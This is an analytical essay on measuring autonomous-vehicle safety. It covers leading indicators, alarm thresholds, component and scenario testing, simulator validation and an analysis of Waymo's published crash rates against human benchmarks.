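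Distance and timing measures are closer to the crash itself. Time-to-collision is the time left before two road users would collide if both kept their present course and speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and conclude that no single measure is valid for every kind of conflict. Ordinary time-to-collision suits one car following another. Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths and conflicts with pedestrians, but it can be calculated only after the encounter is over.

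Extreme value theory turns such measures into an estimate of the crash rate. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, analysts fit a probability distribution to the most critical encounters and extend it to those too rare to observe. Suppose that in a million miles the time-to-collision falls below 1 second in 800 encounters, below 0.75 seconds in 200 and below 0.5 seconds in 50. The number falls by a factor of four with each quarter of a second, so two more steps give about 3 encounters that reach zero, which are collisions. This method needs far less driving than counting crashes, but the estimate depends heavily on the fitted pattern. If the number fell by a factor of three at each step, the estimate would be about 10 collisions, and if it fell by a factor of five, little more than one.

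Salah and colleagues cite studies by Anis and colleagues from 2025 and 2026 that applied extreme value models to road-user movements recorded by automated vehicles, including near misses with roadside infrastructure. These studies show that a fleet's own sensors can supply the data for such models. Extrapolating from near misses to collisions still assumes that collisions are the extreme of the same range. That is reasonable for a car that follows too closely, because its margin can shrink from one second to half a second to none. It is doubtful when the danger is a pedestrian the car never detects, because the wide margins it keeps around other pedestrians would not reveal that failure.

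A software update can also change the measurement itself. Salah and colleagues warn that a perception system can do well on standard detection benchmarks and still produce tracks too unstable to support conclusions about near misses, for example because it swaps the identities of two pedestrians. If a company calculates time-to-collision from the car's own tracks, retraining the perception network changes both how the car drives and how near misses are measured. Recorded near misses might fall by a third because the cars leave more room, or because the new network produces fewer phantom tracks. Processing the recordings from both releases with the same tracking program would separate these explanations.

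A company could try to validate its indicator on its own fleet by checking whether releases with more hard braking also have more injury crashes. El Español gives Waymo's rate as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a release that drives 32 million miles would have about 21, and that number would typically vary by four or five by chance alone. If the Virginia result held for software, doubled hard braking would add between three and four crashes, or about 17%. To detect a difference of that size between two releases reliably, each would need nearly 600 injury crashes, which would take about 880 million miles, or more than four years at four million miles a week. The comparison that UL 4600 highly recommends is therefore feasible for indicators with a strong link to crashes, but a weak link would take longer to detect than any release stays in use.

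### Why fewer disengagements do not mean a safer car

For years the most widely published leading indicator was the disengagement, when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands control back. Disengagements per mile tended to fall as companies tested more, but that alone is not enough to conclude that the cars became safer.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a passive disengagement, the car's own systems detect a fault or a danger and hand over. In an active one, the car has noticed nothing and the driver intervenes. Both depend on a human supervisor, so the rate measures the software and the supervisor together. Zhao and colleagues add that better software probably makes supervisors worse at their job, since drivers who trust the car pay less attention and are slower to believe that it needs help. With invented figures per 100,000 miles, the effect could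 look like this:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations the software creates | 10 | 10 |
| Those in which the driver takes over | 9 | 6 |
| Needless takeovers | 11 | 4 |
| Reported disengagements | 20 | 10 |
| Dangerous situations nobody catches | 1 | 4 |

The reported rate halves, although the software is exactly as dangerous as before and four times as many dangerous situations go uncaught.

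*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* is an example of this mistaken inference. It combines a rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles with an estimate that 2% to 8% of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision. From these it calculates one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which it compares favourably with human drivers. But the calculation applies the 2% to 8% to all disengagements, not only critical ones. It also leaves out the dangers that the driver missed, which would hurt people once the driver is gone.

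Even accurate disengagement counts would be hard to compare. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies choose their own routes, environments and testing strategies, so a low rate may reflect easy streets. They argue that such data can be useful for monitoring without supporting claims about which system is safer. The California DMV likewise says in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the state's disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies. California did not require the reports from vehicles in commercial deployment, and in April 2026 it dropped them altogether.

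A disengagement count can still help with planning and debugging, since many disengagements are near misses that engineers can learn from. A company could also treat a sudden rise in the count as an alarm, because a safer car probably wouldn't suddenly need more takeovers unless the drivers or routes had changed. A fall supports a safety claim only if the company can show that its drivers stayed equally vigilant, for instance by staging hazards on a test track and recording how often the drivers intervene.

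### Choosing the alarm level

There are three common sources for a threshold, and each leaves a different gap.

A limit at the human crash rate fits the claim "no worse than a human driver", but it makes a poor alarm for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. El Español reports 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo on the same streets. At four million miles a week, that is about 15 crashes a week for human drivers and 2.7 for the fleet. Human driving would trigger an alarm set at 24 crashes a week by chance about 2% of the time. If the fleet's crash rate rose fivefold, that alarm would miss the rise in more than 99% of weeks. An alarm set at seven crashes, based on the fleet's own record, has the same 2% false-alarm rate and would detect the rise in the first week 98% of the time.

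The rise in risk that a threshold can miss depends on whose comparison with human drivers is used. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for Waymo than for human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, so a threshold set at the human rate would miss a threefold rise.

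Human crash rates also vary from place to place. Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is 1.98 injury crashes per million miles, according to *Data*, so a threshold set at the overall figure of 3.77 would permit nearly twice the local human rate there. Waymo has also studied how crash risk varies with time and location. Its blog post, republished by Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*, contrasts a Tuesday-morning motorway commute with downtown nightlife at 2 a.m. on a weekend. The benchmark also keeps falling. The national rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

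The company can instead use a risk budget, which divides the total harm it accepts among causes, as Denney and Pai do for their taxiing aircraft. The thresholds then add up to the safety target, and a violation points to a particular cause. But finer division slows detection. If the company splits the limit of one event per million miles equally among ten causes, each has 0.1 events in an average week. With the alarm set at two events, the company has a 1.8% chance of detecting a doubled rate for one cause in a given week, and detection takes about 57 weeks on average. For rare causes, the company therefore needs either a leading indicator or a pooled count that covers several causes.

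A threshold based on the fleet's own past performance gives the most sensitive alarm, but it doesn't show whether the past rate was acceptable. It can also miss a slow rise in risk if the company keeps updating the baseline. Suppose injury crashes per mile rise by 10% each quarter and each quarter's threshold comes from the quarter before. With about 33 such crashes in 50 million miles, a 10% rise is well within chance, so no quarter stands out, even though the rate more than doubles in two years. A threshold tied to one named release and its mileage would prevent this.

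These sources work better together because a company can investigate when a count leaves its normal range and restrict the fleet when it reaches the limit that the safety case allows. The two levels should usually be far apart. If they are close, the fleet has little margin, and chance alone will often make the safety case's claim look false.

A change in the mix of roads can trigger a fleet-wide alarm on its own. If a fleet has 6 minor crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, moving from an even split of miles to three-quarters downtown raises its overall rate by 25%. A good fleet average can also hide a local problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes how repeated construction-zone incidents led Waymo to stop driverless freeway rides while its overall crash record was far better than that of human drivers. Separate SPIs for each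 city and road type reduce both problems, but they have smaller counts and produce more false alarms.

### When engineers train against the indicator

A leading indicator predicts crashes because the same driving causes both the crashes and the events it counts. Once engineers optimise the indicator, they can reduce those events without reducing crashes. Zhao and colleagues raise this concern about disengagements, where public reporting gives companies a reason to reduce the number of takeovers instead of the danger. The effect can be stronger with a learned controller, because developers can put the indicator into the training objective.

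Suppose a fleet brakes hard 100 times per million miles, 60 times for phantom obstacles and 40 times for real hazards. One retrained network removes 50 of the phantom events and still brakes hard for every real hazard. Another halves both kinds of braking. Both networks now brake hard 50 times per million miles, which is within an SPI limit of 60. But the second network brakes too gently for 20 real hazards per million miles. If one in 40 of those ends in an injury, that adds 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet that started at Waymo's rate of 0.67 would have 1.17.

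An indicator can miss a rise in risk if its definition of an event leaves out some dangerous behaviour. California now asks companies with testing permits to report braking that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and takes at least 3 metres per second off the car's speed, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. A network trained to avoid reportable events could learn to brake at 4.9 metres per second squared, which would not be reported. From 40 miles per hour, it would then need about 33 metres to stop, compared with 20 metres at 8 metres per second squared. Braking on a street with a limit of 25 miles per hour would also go unreported, however hard it was.

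A company can make an SPI harder to tune against by adding a second one that the same tuning would worsen. If hard braking is an SPI, the company can add one for late braking or for the smallest distance to a pedestrian, which would get worse if the network reduced hard braking by braking too gently. The company can also keep some measures away from the people who train the network and choose its releases. Crash counts from outside sources, such as insurers or police, are harder to tune against than anything the company calculates from its own logs, although Lin and colleagues note that the operator usually has the most complete data as well as an interest in the result.

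A threshold also needs review whenever developers train a new release to meet it. If the old network had one injury crash per 150 hard-braking events and developers then penalised hard braking in training, that ratio may not hold for the new network. The company has to estimate it again from crashes, and until it has enough of them, meeting the threshold is weak evidence about injuries.

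## Tests of trained components and whole vehicles

A release rarely stays on the road long enough to show how its indicators relate to injuries. Engineers therefore also test individual components whose failures are frequent enough to count, then calculate how often those failures should lead to a crash.

### From a miss rate to a collision rate

Suppose a robotaxi meets one pedestrian per mile who might cross its path, and its trained detector misses 1 in 10,000 of them. A second layer, such as emergency braking with its own radar, fails to respond to 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the detector missed. Of the cases that get past both layers, only 1 in 100 ends in a collision, because most people step back or the car happens to pass clear of them. These invented figures multiply to:

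*1 encounter per mile × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001 collisions per mile*

That is one collision per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million miles without a collision, but demonstrating the miss rate would take only about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. A test fleet could collect those for each release, so "at most 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters" is a practical SPI.

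The second layer is then in doubt, because the multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. Both the camera and the radar may miss a child half hidden behind a parked van. The emergency brake could work 99% of the time in tests with dummies in the open, yet fail for half of the people it is needed for. The collision rate would then be one per 2 million miles, 50 times the claimed rate, and the SPI on the detector would still be within its threshold.

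The company can measure the right rate only on real misses. It needs about 300 of them, all caught by the second layer, which would take 3 million miles of driving at one miss per 10,000 miles. Somebody also has to find each miss in the recordings. A commercial fleet could do this, but it would have to start again whenever either layer changed. Replaying recorded misses through the new second layer would save most of the driving, as long as the recordings contain the raw data from its sensors.

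### Setting a detector's threshold

The same calculation can run backwards, from a system's allowed failure rate to its network's allowed miss rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows one unconfirmed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

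If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the system fails when 7 or more of the 12 images are misses:

*P(failure) = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)^(12 − k)*

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. The result reaches 1 in 5,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives a failure about once in 20,000 approaches. Pai calculates that engineers need at least 26,393 independent images to check the miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

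A network that misses one image in ten can meet a target of one failure in 5,000 approaches, but only because the model treats the images as independent. The 12 successive images show the same sign in the same light. Suppose that on one approach in 1,000, glare hides the sign in all of them. The miss rate per image rises from 10% to only about 10.1%, which would be hard to notice in a test, but the system now fails on at least one approach in 1,000, five times as often as the safety assessment allows.

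Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that engineers can still use the model to set requirements if they verify the finished system on real image sequences. That is reasonable, but it means that an SPI on misses per image cannot replace one on unconfirmed signs per approach. The requirements also ignore false detections, which Pai says makes them too optimistic. According to Pai, a 2024 paper by Burton, Herd and Zacchi suggested that evaluating a network's performance together with its uncertainty could help to set such requirements, but did not explain how.

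A single miss rate also averages over conditions. *CUBICS* divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate estimate for each. Its authors trained an object detector on a public set of driving images and tested how many of the people in other images it found:

| Conditions | People in the images | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
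| Rain, at night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

These shares are counted per image and include small, distant figures, so they are weak evidence of how often a car would miss a pedestrian altogether. The comparison between conditions is more useful. The 22 people in fog are fewer than one in a thousand of the total. If the network had missed all of them, the overall share would have dropped by 0.02 percentage points, which is too little for any threshold on that share to detect.

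Because there are so few cases, *CUBICS* starts from a neutral estimate of 50% and updates it with the data, which turns the observed 23% into 25% with a wide margin of uncertainty. It treats fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a situation that needs more data or a restriction on driving. That may be too mild. If the 22 people were independent cases, a network with a true detection rate of 65% would find five or fewer of them only about once in 16,000 tries. But several of them may have been in the same foggy image, in which case they were not independent.

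Mislabelled cases can also easily distort small samples. If the software that labels the weather mistook 1% of the clear daytime cases for fog, the mislabelled cases would outnumber the real fog cases two to one, and the estimate for fog would roughly double to 50%. An SPI for each situation therefore also requires measuring how well the car recognises the situation it is in. *CUBICS* evaluates only one component at a time and leaves combining several for later, so it does not supply the missing number in the pedestrian chain.

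Engineers still have to decide which conditions need their own threshold. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from a hazard and trace its causes. For a self-parking car, the hazard is a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They use a fault tree, which breaks an accident down into the events that could combine to cause it, to identify conditions such as fog, low light, wet ground and speed. A probability model then combines the conditions that the car measures with what engineers know about the network and its training data, and updates the confidence in the detector while the car drives.

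Rules learned from simulated trips refine the limits for each condition. An engineer should read these rules because they can contradict each other, as two of the published ones do. In one combination of lighting, visibility and sun angle, one rule places the car outside its ODD above about 44 km/h, but another places it inside above 57 km/h if the rain is light enough. Both rules apply at 60 km/h in such rain.

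### A checker beside the trained planner

A trained planner is harder to score than a detector, because a pedestrian is either there or not, while many different paths through a junction are acceptable. The doer/checker design avoids this problem by not relying on the planner for safety. The trained planner, the "doer", proposes a path. Conventional software, the "checker", compares the path with written rules, for example that the car must always be able to stop before reaching an object in its lane. The car follows the path if it passes and otherwise switches to a fallback, such as a controlled stop. The classical safety stack in the Mercedes-Benz CLA has a similar role.

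A rule-based checker suits a nondeterministic planner because it examines every path, whether a random number or an unusual shadow led the planner to choose it. Engineers can verify the rules by conventional methods and concentrate the safety case on them. However, if the checker gets its list of objects from the same trained detector as the planner, and the detector misses a pedestrian, the checker can approve a path through that person. The rules also don't cover every hazard. A rule about stopping distance, for example, won't help with a flooded underpass. Vetoing a path can also cause a collision, because a car that brakes suddenly can be hit from behind.

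An SPI on the checker requires a record of the checker's right and wrong decisions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes how analysts could produce one. When the checker allows a path, they can usually tell from the next few seconds of the recording whether it should have. When it intervenes, the car doesn't follow the original path, so analysts have to simulate what the car would have done and how other road users would have responded. They also need a simulation when the checker misses a hazard but something else, such as an alert driver in the other car, prevents the crash.

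The analysts' judgements can depend on small differences. In an invented log, the checker intervenes when an object is 22.4 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 7.3 metres per second, and the analysts judge this needless. Two decisions later, the object is 20.9 metres ahead and the gap is closing at the same speed. The checker allows the path, and the analysts judge that it should have intervened.

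The same example has 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. The checker was therefore right 99.992% of the time and would meet a threshold of one wrong decision in 10,000. But nearly all of those decisions were easy. If only 100 of them involved a real hazard, the checker missed 2% of the hazards, twice the rate allowed for the second layer in the pedestrian chain. The useful SPI is the fraction of hazards missed, which takes far more driving to measure than errors per decision.

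Vetoes are much easier to count, but a fall in vetoes is as ambiguous as a fall in disengagements. After an update, the planner may be proposing fewer dangerous paths, or the checker may be missing hazards because of a new detector. To tell these apart, engineers can feed the checker dangerous paths on purpose. If it rejects 300 in a row, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 paths of that kind. This tests the checker's rules but not its perception, which engineers have to test separately with hazards that are hard for its sensors to detect.

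### Scenario tests and simulators

Tests of the whole vehicle don't need assumptions about how the layers fail together, because both layers are running. In scenario-based testing, engineers set up a specific situation on a track or in a simulator, such as a car cutting in, and observe how the vehicle responds. This produces difficult situations much faster than ordinary driving. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) say that companies generally prefer this method to collecting miles, but argue that engineers cannot yet use it to determine when to stop testing or how much risk is left.

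Testers often measure progress by coverage, the share of the listed combinations of road, weather and traffic that they have tried. Full coverage does not give a failure rate, because the list does not include how often each combination occurs in real traffic. To get a rate, testers have to weight the results:

*failure rate per scenario = sum over types of (share of real driving × failure probability within the type)*

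Nor is scenario testing always the better way to find faults. Zhao and colleagues adapt a model from software testing that compares it with random sampling of everyday situations. The table applies the model to two invented faults, each of which causes one failure per 100,000 everyday situations. The testers can afford 10,000 tests and divide driving into 100 types of situation:

| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
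|---|---|---|
| Share of everyday situations | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Failures within the type | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that 10,000 random situations reveal it | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that 100 tests of each type reveal it | 63% | 1% |

Scenario testing is much better at finding the rare-type fault because it runs a hundred tests of a situation that random driving would meet about ten times. For the common-type fault, most of its tests cover other situations. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation, on average. Testers can fix many such faults without making the product noticeably safer. The model assumes that a repair removes a fault and adds none, which is optimistic for a retrained network.

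A stopping rule should follow from the risk the company accepts. If the safety case allows one failure per 10,000 scenarios, the testers can stop after 30,000 scenarios without a failure, provided they drew the scenarios at their natural frequencies and didn't repair anything during testing.

Staging 30,000 scenarios on a track is impractical, so most of them have to run in a simulator, which then has to be validated. Zhao and colleagues propose testing whether the simulator gives the same failure rate as the road. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%. Engineers then improve the simulator, which produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%)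 and narrowly meets the 95% requirement. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate the near-miss rate at 2.83%, with a 95% range from 2.69% to 2.98%.

That narrow range applies to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%. A tolerance of 2 points is also large relative to a rate of 2.83%, and repeating the test until the simulator passes makes an inaccurate one more likely to pass. Rare failures are even harder to check, because a few hundred road scenarios will probably contain no crashes, and a simulator that never produces any will match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that trust in a simulator also needs prior evidence about its physical models and how engineers developed it.

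They recommend repeating the comparison once the fleet has produced more data on the road. The repeated comparison would make a good SPI. Its claim would be that the simulator predicts the fleet's near-miss rate to within 2 points, and a violation would cast doubt on every part of the safety case that relies on simulated tests.

### An outside test of a complete driving system

Most companies publish little about their own scenario tests. A group led from the University of Michigan has designed a two-part scenario test that an outside body could run without knowing how the car works inside. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

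The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving licence test and examines one skill at a time. To test how a vehicle responds when another car cuts in, the testers extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from recorded traffic. They ranked the possible cases by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, left out the trivial and impossible ones, and sampled the difficult ones most densely. A vehicle passes if it avoids a collision in every case.

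Liu and colleagues attach a 95% confidence level to a pass. Unlike the confidence bounds on a fleet's record, that level depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass cases close to it. For the cut-in test, they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. That is plausible for a controller that responds smoothly to small changes in its input, but much less so for a network that can respond abruptly to them.

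The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a vehicle's crash rate by having it drive laps in simulated traffic, where the other drivers sometimes overlook a neighbouring car, as people do. The designers adjusted these errors until simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. Crashes this rare would take too long to simulate, so the simulator makes dangerous moves more frequent and gives each resulting crash less weight. If a driver would naturally cut in sharply once in 10,000 opportunities and the simulator makes it happen once in 10, a crash that follows counts as one-thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives the right rate on average.

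The simulator decides which vehicle should misbehave by estimating where a human-like driver would be likely to crash. A learned controller might instead fail in a situation that people find easy. The simulator would not make that situation more frequent, so finding the fault could take a very long run.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the university's test town. The system passed 6 of the 14 skills. In about 3,500 laps, it crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The testers gave the software the true position of every object, so the result excludes perception errors. The result also describes old software, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous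 Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same crash rate.

The crash rate of a car that crashes every 330 miles is easy to measure. The method will face a harder test with a car that crashes about as rarely as human drivers do, because small errors in the simulated traffic could decide the result. The method is probably more reliable for comparing two releases of one system, because both would face the same errors. A company could make the simulated crash rate an SPI, measure it for every candidate release, and reject any release that is clearly worse than the one on the road.

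The laps also revealed faults that a list of scenarios would probably have missed. At one small roundabout, the car stopped and stayed stuck if another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed this fault after the testers reported it. At a junction, the car stopped during its green light because it expected a vehicle facing a red light to drive on. Both faults would add to a fleet's count of stops in live lanes, although neither is a crash.

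Autoware.Universe passed some skill tests without driving well. It avoided every car that cut in, but it overreacted in 81% of the runs, which could cause rear-end collisions on a real road. It also avoided every collision when a vehicle travelling in the same direction drifted into its lane, but in 51% of those runs it left too little room at first. Both results would be perfect under a threshold based only on collisions.

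Liu and colleagues also tried two of the skills on a test track with a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5. The car passed all ten cases, five for each skill. They rightly present this as a demonstration that the method works on real cars, because ten passes in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 26%.

### Running the same scenario again

To allow for nondeterminism, the Michigan testers ran every case of the Behavioral Competency Test three times, and a collision in any of the three runs counted as a failure. These are the results for the eight skills that Autoware.Universe failed:

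| Situation | Cases | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle enters its lane | 51 | 153 | 109 |
| Other vehicle turns left across its path | 99 | 297 | 165 |
| Car makes an unprotected left turn | 91 | 273 | 7 |
| Other vehicle turns right | 72 | 216 | 6 |
| Car makes a right turn | 37 | 111 | 36 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 99 | 78 |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 120 | 8 |
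| Other vehicle merges into the roundabout | 74 | 222 | 102 |

In three skills (the oncoming vehicle, the car's own left turn and its merge into the roundabout), at least one case ended in a collision on some runs and not on others, although the testers had set it up identically. If every case had the same outcome in all three runs, each count in the last column would be a multiple of three, but the counts for these skills are 109, 7 and 8. The other five counts are multiples of three, which may reflect consistent outcomes or chance.

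The testers had bypassed perception, so the variation came from the rest of the driving software or from the simulator rather than from a trained detector. Liu and colleagues designed the repeats to allow for both sources. To separate these causes for a learned planner, engineers can rerun the scenario with the planner's random numbers fixed. If the outcome stops varying, the planner's random choices were responsible. If it still varies, the likely cause is something like a message that reaches one program slightly earlier on some runs.

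Three runs can reveal frequent variation but will often miss occasional failures. A car that crashes in 10% of its attempts at a case has a 73% chance of passing all three. Ruling out a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a crash, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Ruling out 1% for each of the 91 left-turn cases would take about 27,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a track.

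The rule that one collision fails the whole skill also makes the same car more likely to fail when it is tested more. A car with a 0.1% chance of crashing in each left-turn run would fail the test 24% of the time with three runs per case and 94% of the time with thirty. An SPI on the failure rate avoids this if the safety case specifies an acceptable rate and the tester compares the upper confidence bound with it.

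Repeating a test also does not replace testing new cases. If a network is sensitive to small changes in its input, a sensible plan is to run many slightly different cases a few times each, then repeat those with mixed results or narrow margins until the failure rate is clear.

### Instructions from passengers

Driving systems that accept spoken or written instructions add another source of variation, since passengers can ask for the same thing in many ways. Yu and colleagues show how a safety case could handle this variation, using SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator.

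Yu and colleagues begin with a standard hazard analysis, which combines each way a function could fail with the situations in which the failure would matter. For SimLingo, they list nine such situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. An instruction to speed up, for example, may be harmless on an empty road but deadly near a yellow light. Because a standard analysis covers only what can go wrong, they add "safe events", in which the car should follow the instruction.

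The analysis produces two reusable pieces of argument, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts safe ones. Each divides into sub-claims for different driving situations. The claim about safe instructions is included partly because SimLingo has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, which is a requirement of the simulator more than of real roads. The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, applies only within CARLA, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly and the car's only sensor is a camera.

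A company would need an SPI for each of these claims to monitor them. A model that refuses every instruction would never obey a dangerous one, so the share of dangerous instructions obeyed means little without the share of safe ones refused. Both shares depend on perception as well as language. For example, the request to reverse is dangerous only if somebody is behind the car, and a model whose camera does not cover that area has no basis for refusing.

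Suppose testers take the nine situations, write 20 versions of a dangerous instruction for each, and run every version ten times. If SimLingo refuses in all 1,800 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one obeyed instruction in 600. This bound is valid only for those wordings. For new wordings, the test has at most 180 samples, so the bound is one in 60. The test also provides little evidence about how SimLingo responds to a passenger who keeps arguing with the car.

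A checker that vetoes unsafe paths would protect people whatever the passenger said, and it is probably the stronger safeguard. It also complicates counting how often the model obeys dangerous instructions. If SimLingo accepts an instruction to reverse towards a pedestrian and the checker stops the car, nobody is hurt, but the company should still record an obeyed dangerous instruction, because the claim is about how the model responds to instructions and the checker may miss the next pedestrian.

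## What the records of deployed fleets show

Tests only predict how a car will do in traffic, whereas a deployed fleet produces actual crashes. Outsiders can calculate crash rates if they know how far the fleet drove. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not mileage. According to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis by the end of 2025. All five people who wrote the paper work for Waymo.

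Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers, announced in September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and how many fewer crashes it had than human drivers would have had, so the crash counts can be calculated. For example, it reports 55 fewer serious crashes, a 94.82% reduction, so human drivers would have had 55 / 0.9482 = 58 and Waymo had 3.

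| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The counts include every crash in which a moving or waiting Waymo car and another road user touched, whoever was at fault. They leave out parked cars and crashes that a Waymo car may have provoked without contact. Police records of human crashes leave these out too, so the comparison is fair, but an SPI built on it would not count a crash between two other cars caused by a car braking suddenly.

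### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark starts from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then makes three adjustments.

The human benchmark for a fleet's crash rate counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's rate counts each of its cars that crashes, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet as safe as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

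It also weights the human rate by where its own cars drive:

*benchmark = sum over areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area) × (human crash rate in the area)*

Suppose human drivers have 5 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.6. If a robotaxi fleet drives 60% of its miles downtown, its human benchmark is 3.8. Scanlon and colleagues cite a San Francisco study in which Waymo's early test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county, but after the commercial launch the benchmark rose to over 30% above the county rate.

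Waymo assumes that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police and raises the human crash rate to account for this. It describes its data as "unequivocal" in showing that at least 841 people avoided injuries, but this number depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes, about 510 more than Waymo had, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious crashes and airbag deployments, which probably understates the human rates slightly.

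Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, when ride-hailing cars are busy, so this omission probably favours the human drivers. The benchmark may also be out of date. File names in Waymo's (2025) release notes show that it was then using human crash data from 2022. If the current human rate were a fifth lower, the expected number of serious crashes would be 46 and the reduction would still be about 94%.

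### What three serious crashes can support

Chance affects a count of three a great deal. The exact 95% Poisson interval for the average runs from 0.62 crashes, at which three or more would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 8.77 crashes, at which three or fewer would be equally rare. Compared with the 58 crashes expected at the human rate, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. For injury crashes, the same method gives a reduction of between 79% and 85%.

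The interval allows for chance but not for errors in the benchmark or the count. Even if the benchmark were twice the true human rate, Waymo's rate would still be well below the true one. The count could rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. With six serious crashes instead of three, the upper end of the interval would be 23% of the human rate.

The record can therefore support a threshold for serious crashes at the human rate, half of it or a fifth of it, but not a tenth. The measured rate is 5% of the human rate, but the upper end of its uncertainty interval is above 10%.

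Claims about individual cities are weaker. The table uses the one-sided 95% confidence bound, which for three crashes is 7.75:

| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | Upper bound, as a share of the local human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
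| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 13% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so the data do not rule out a Waymo rate 1.5 times the human rate.

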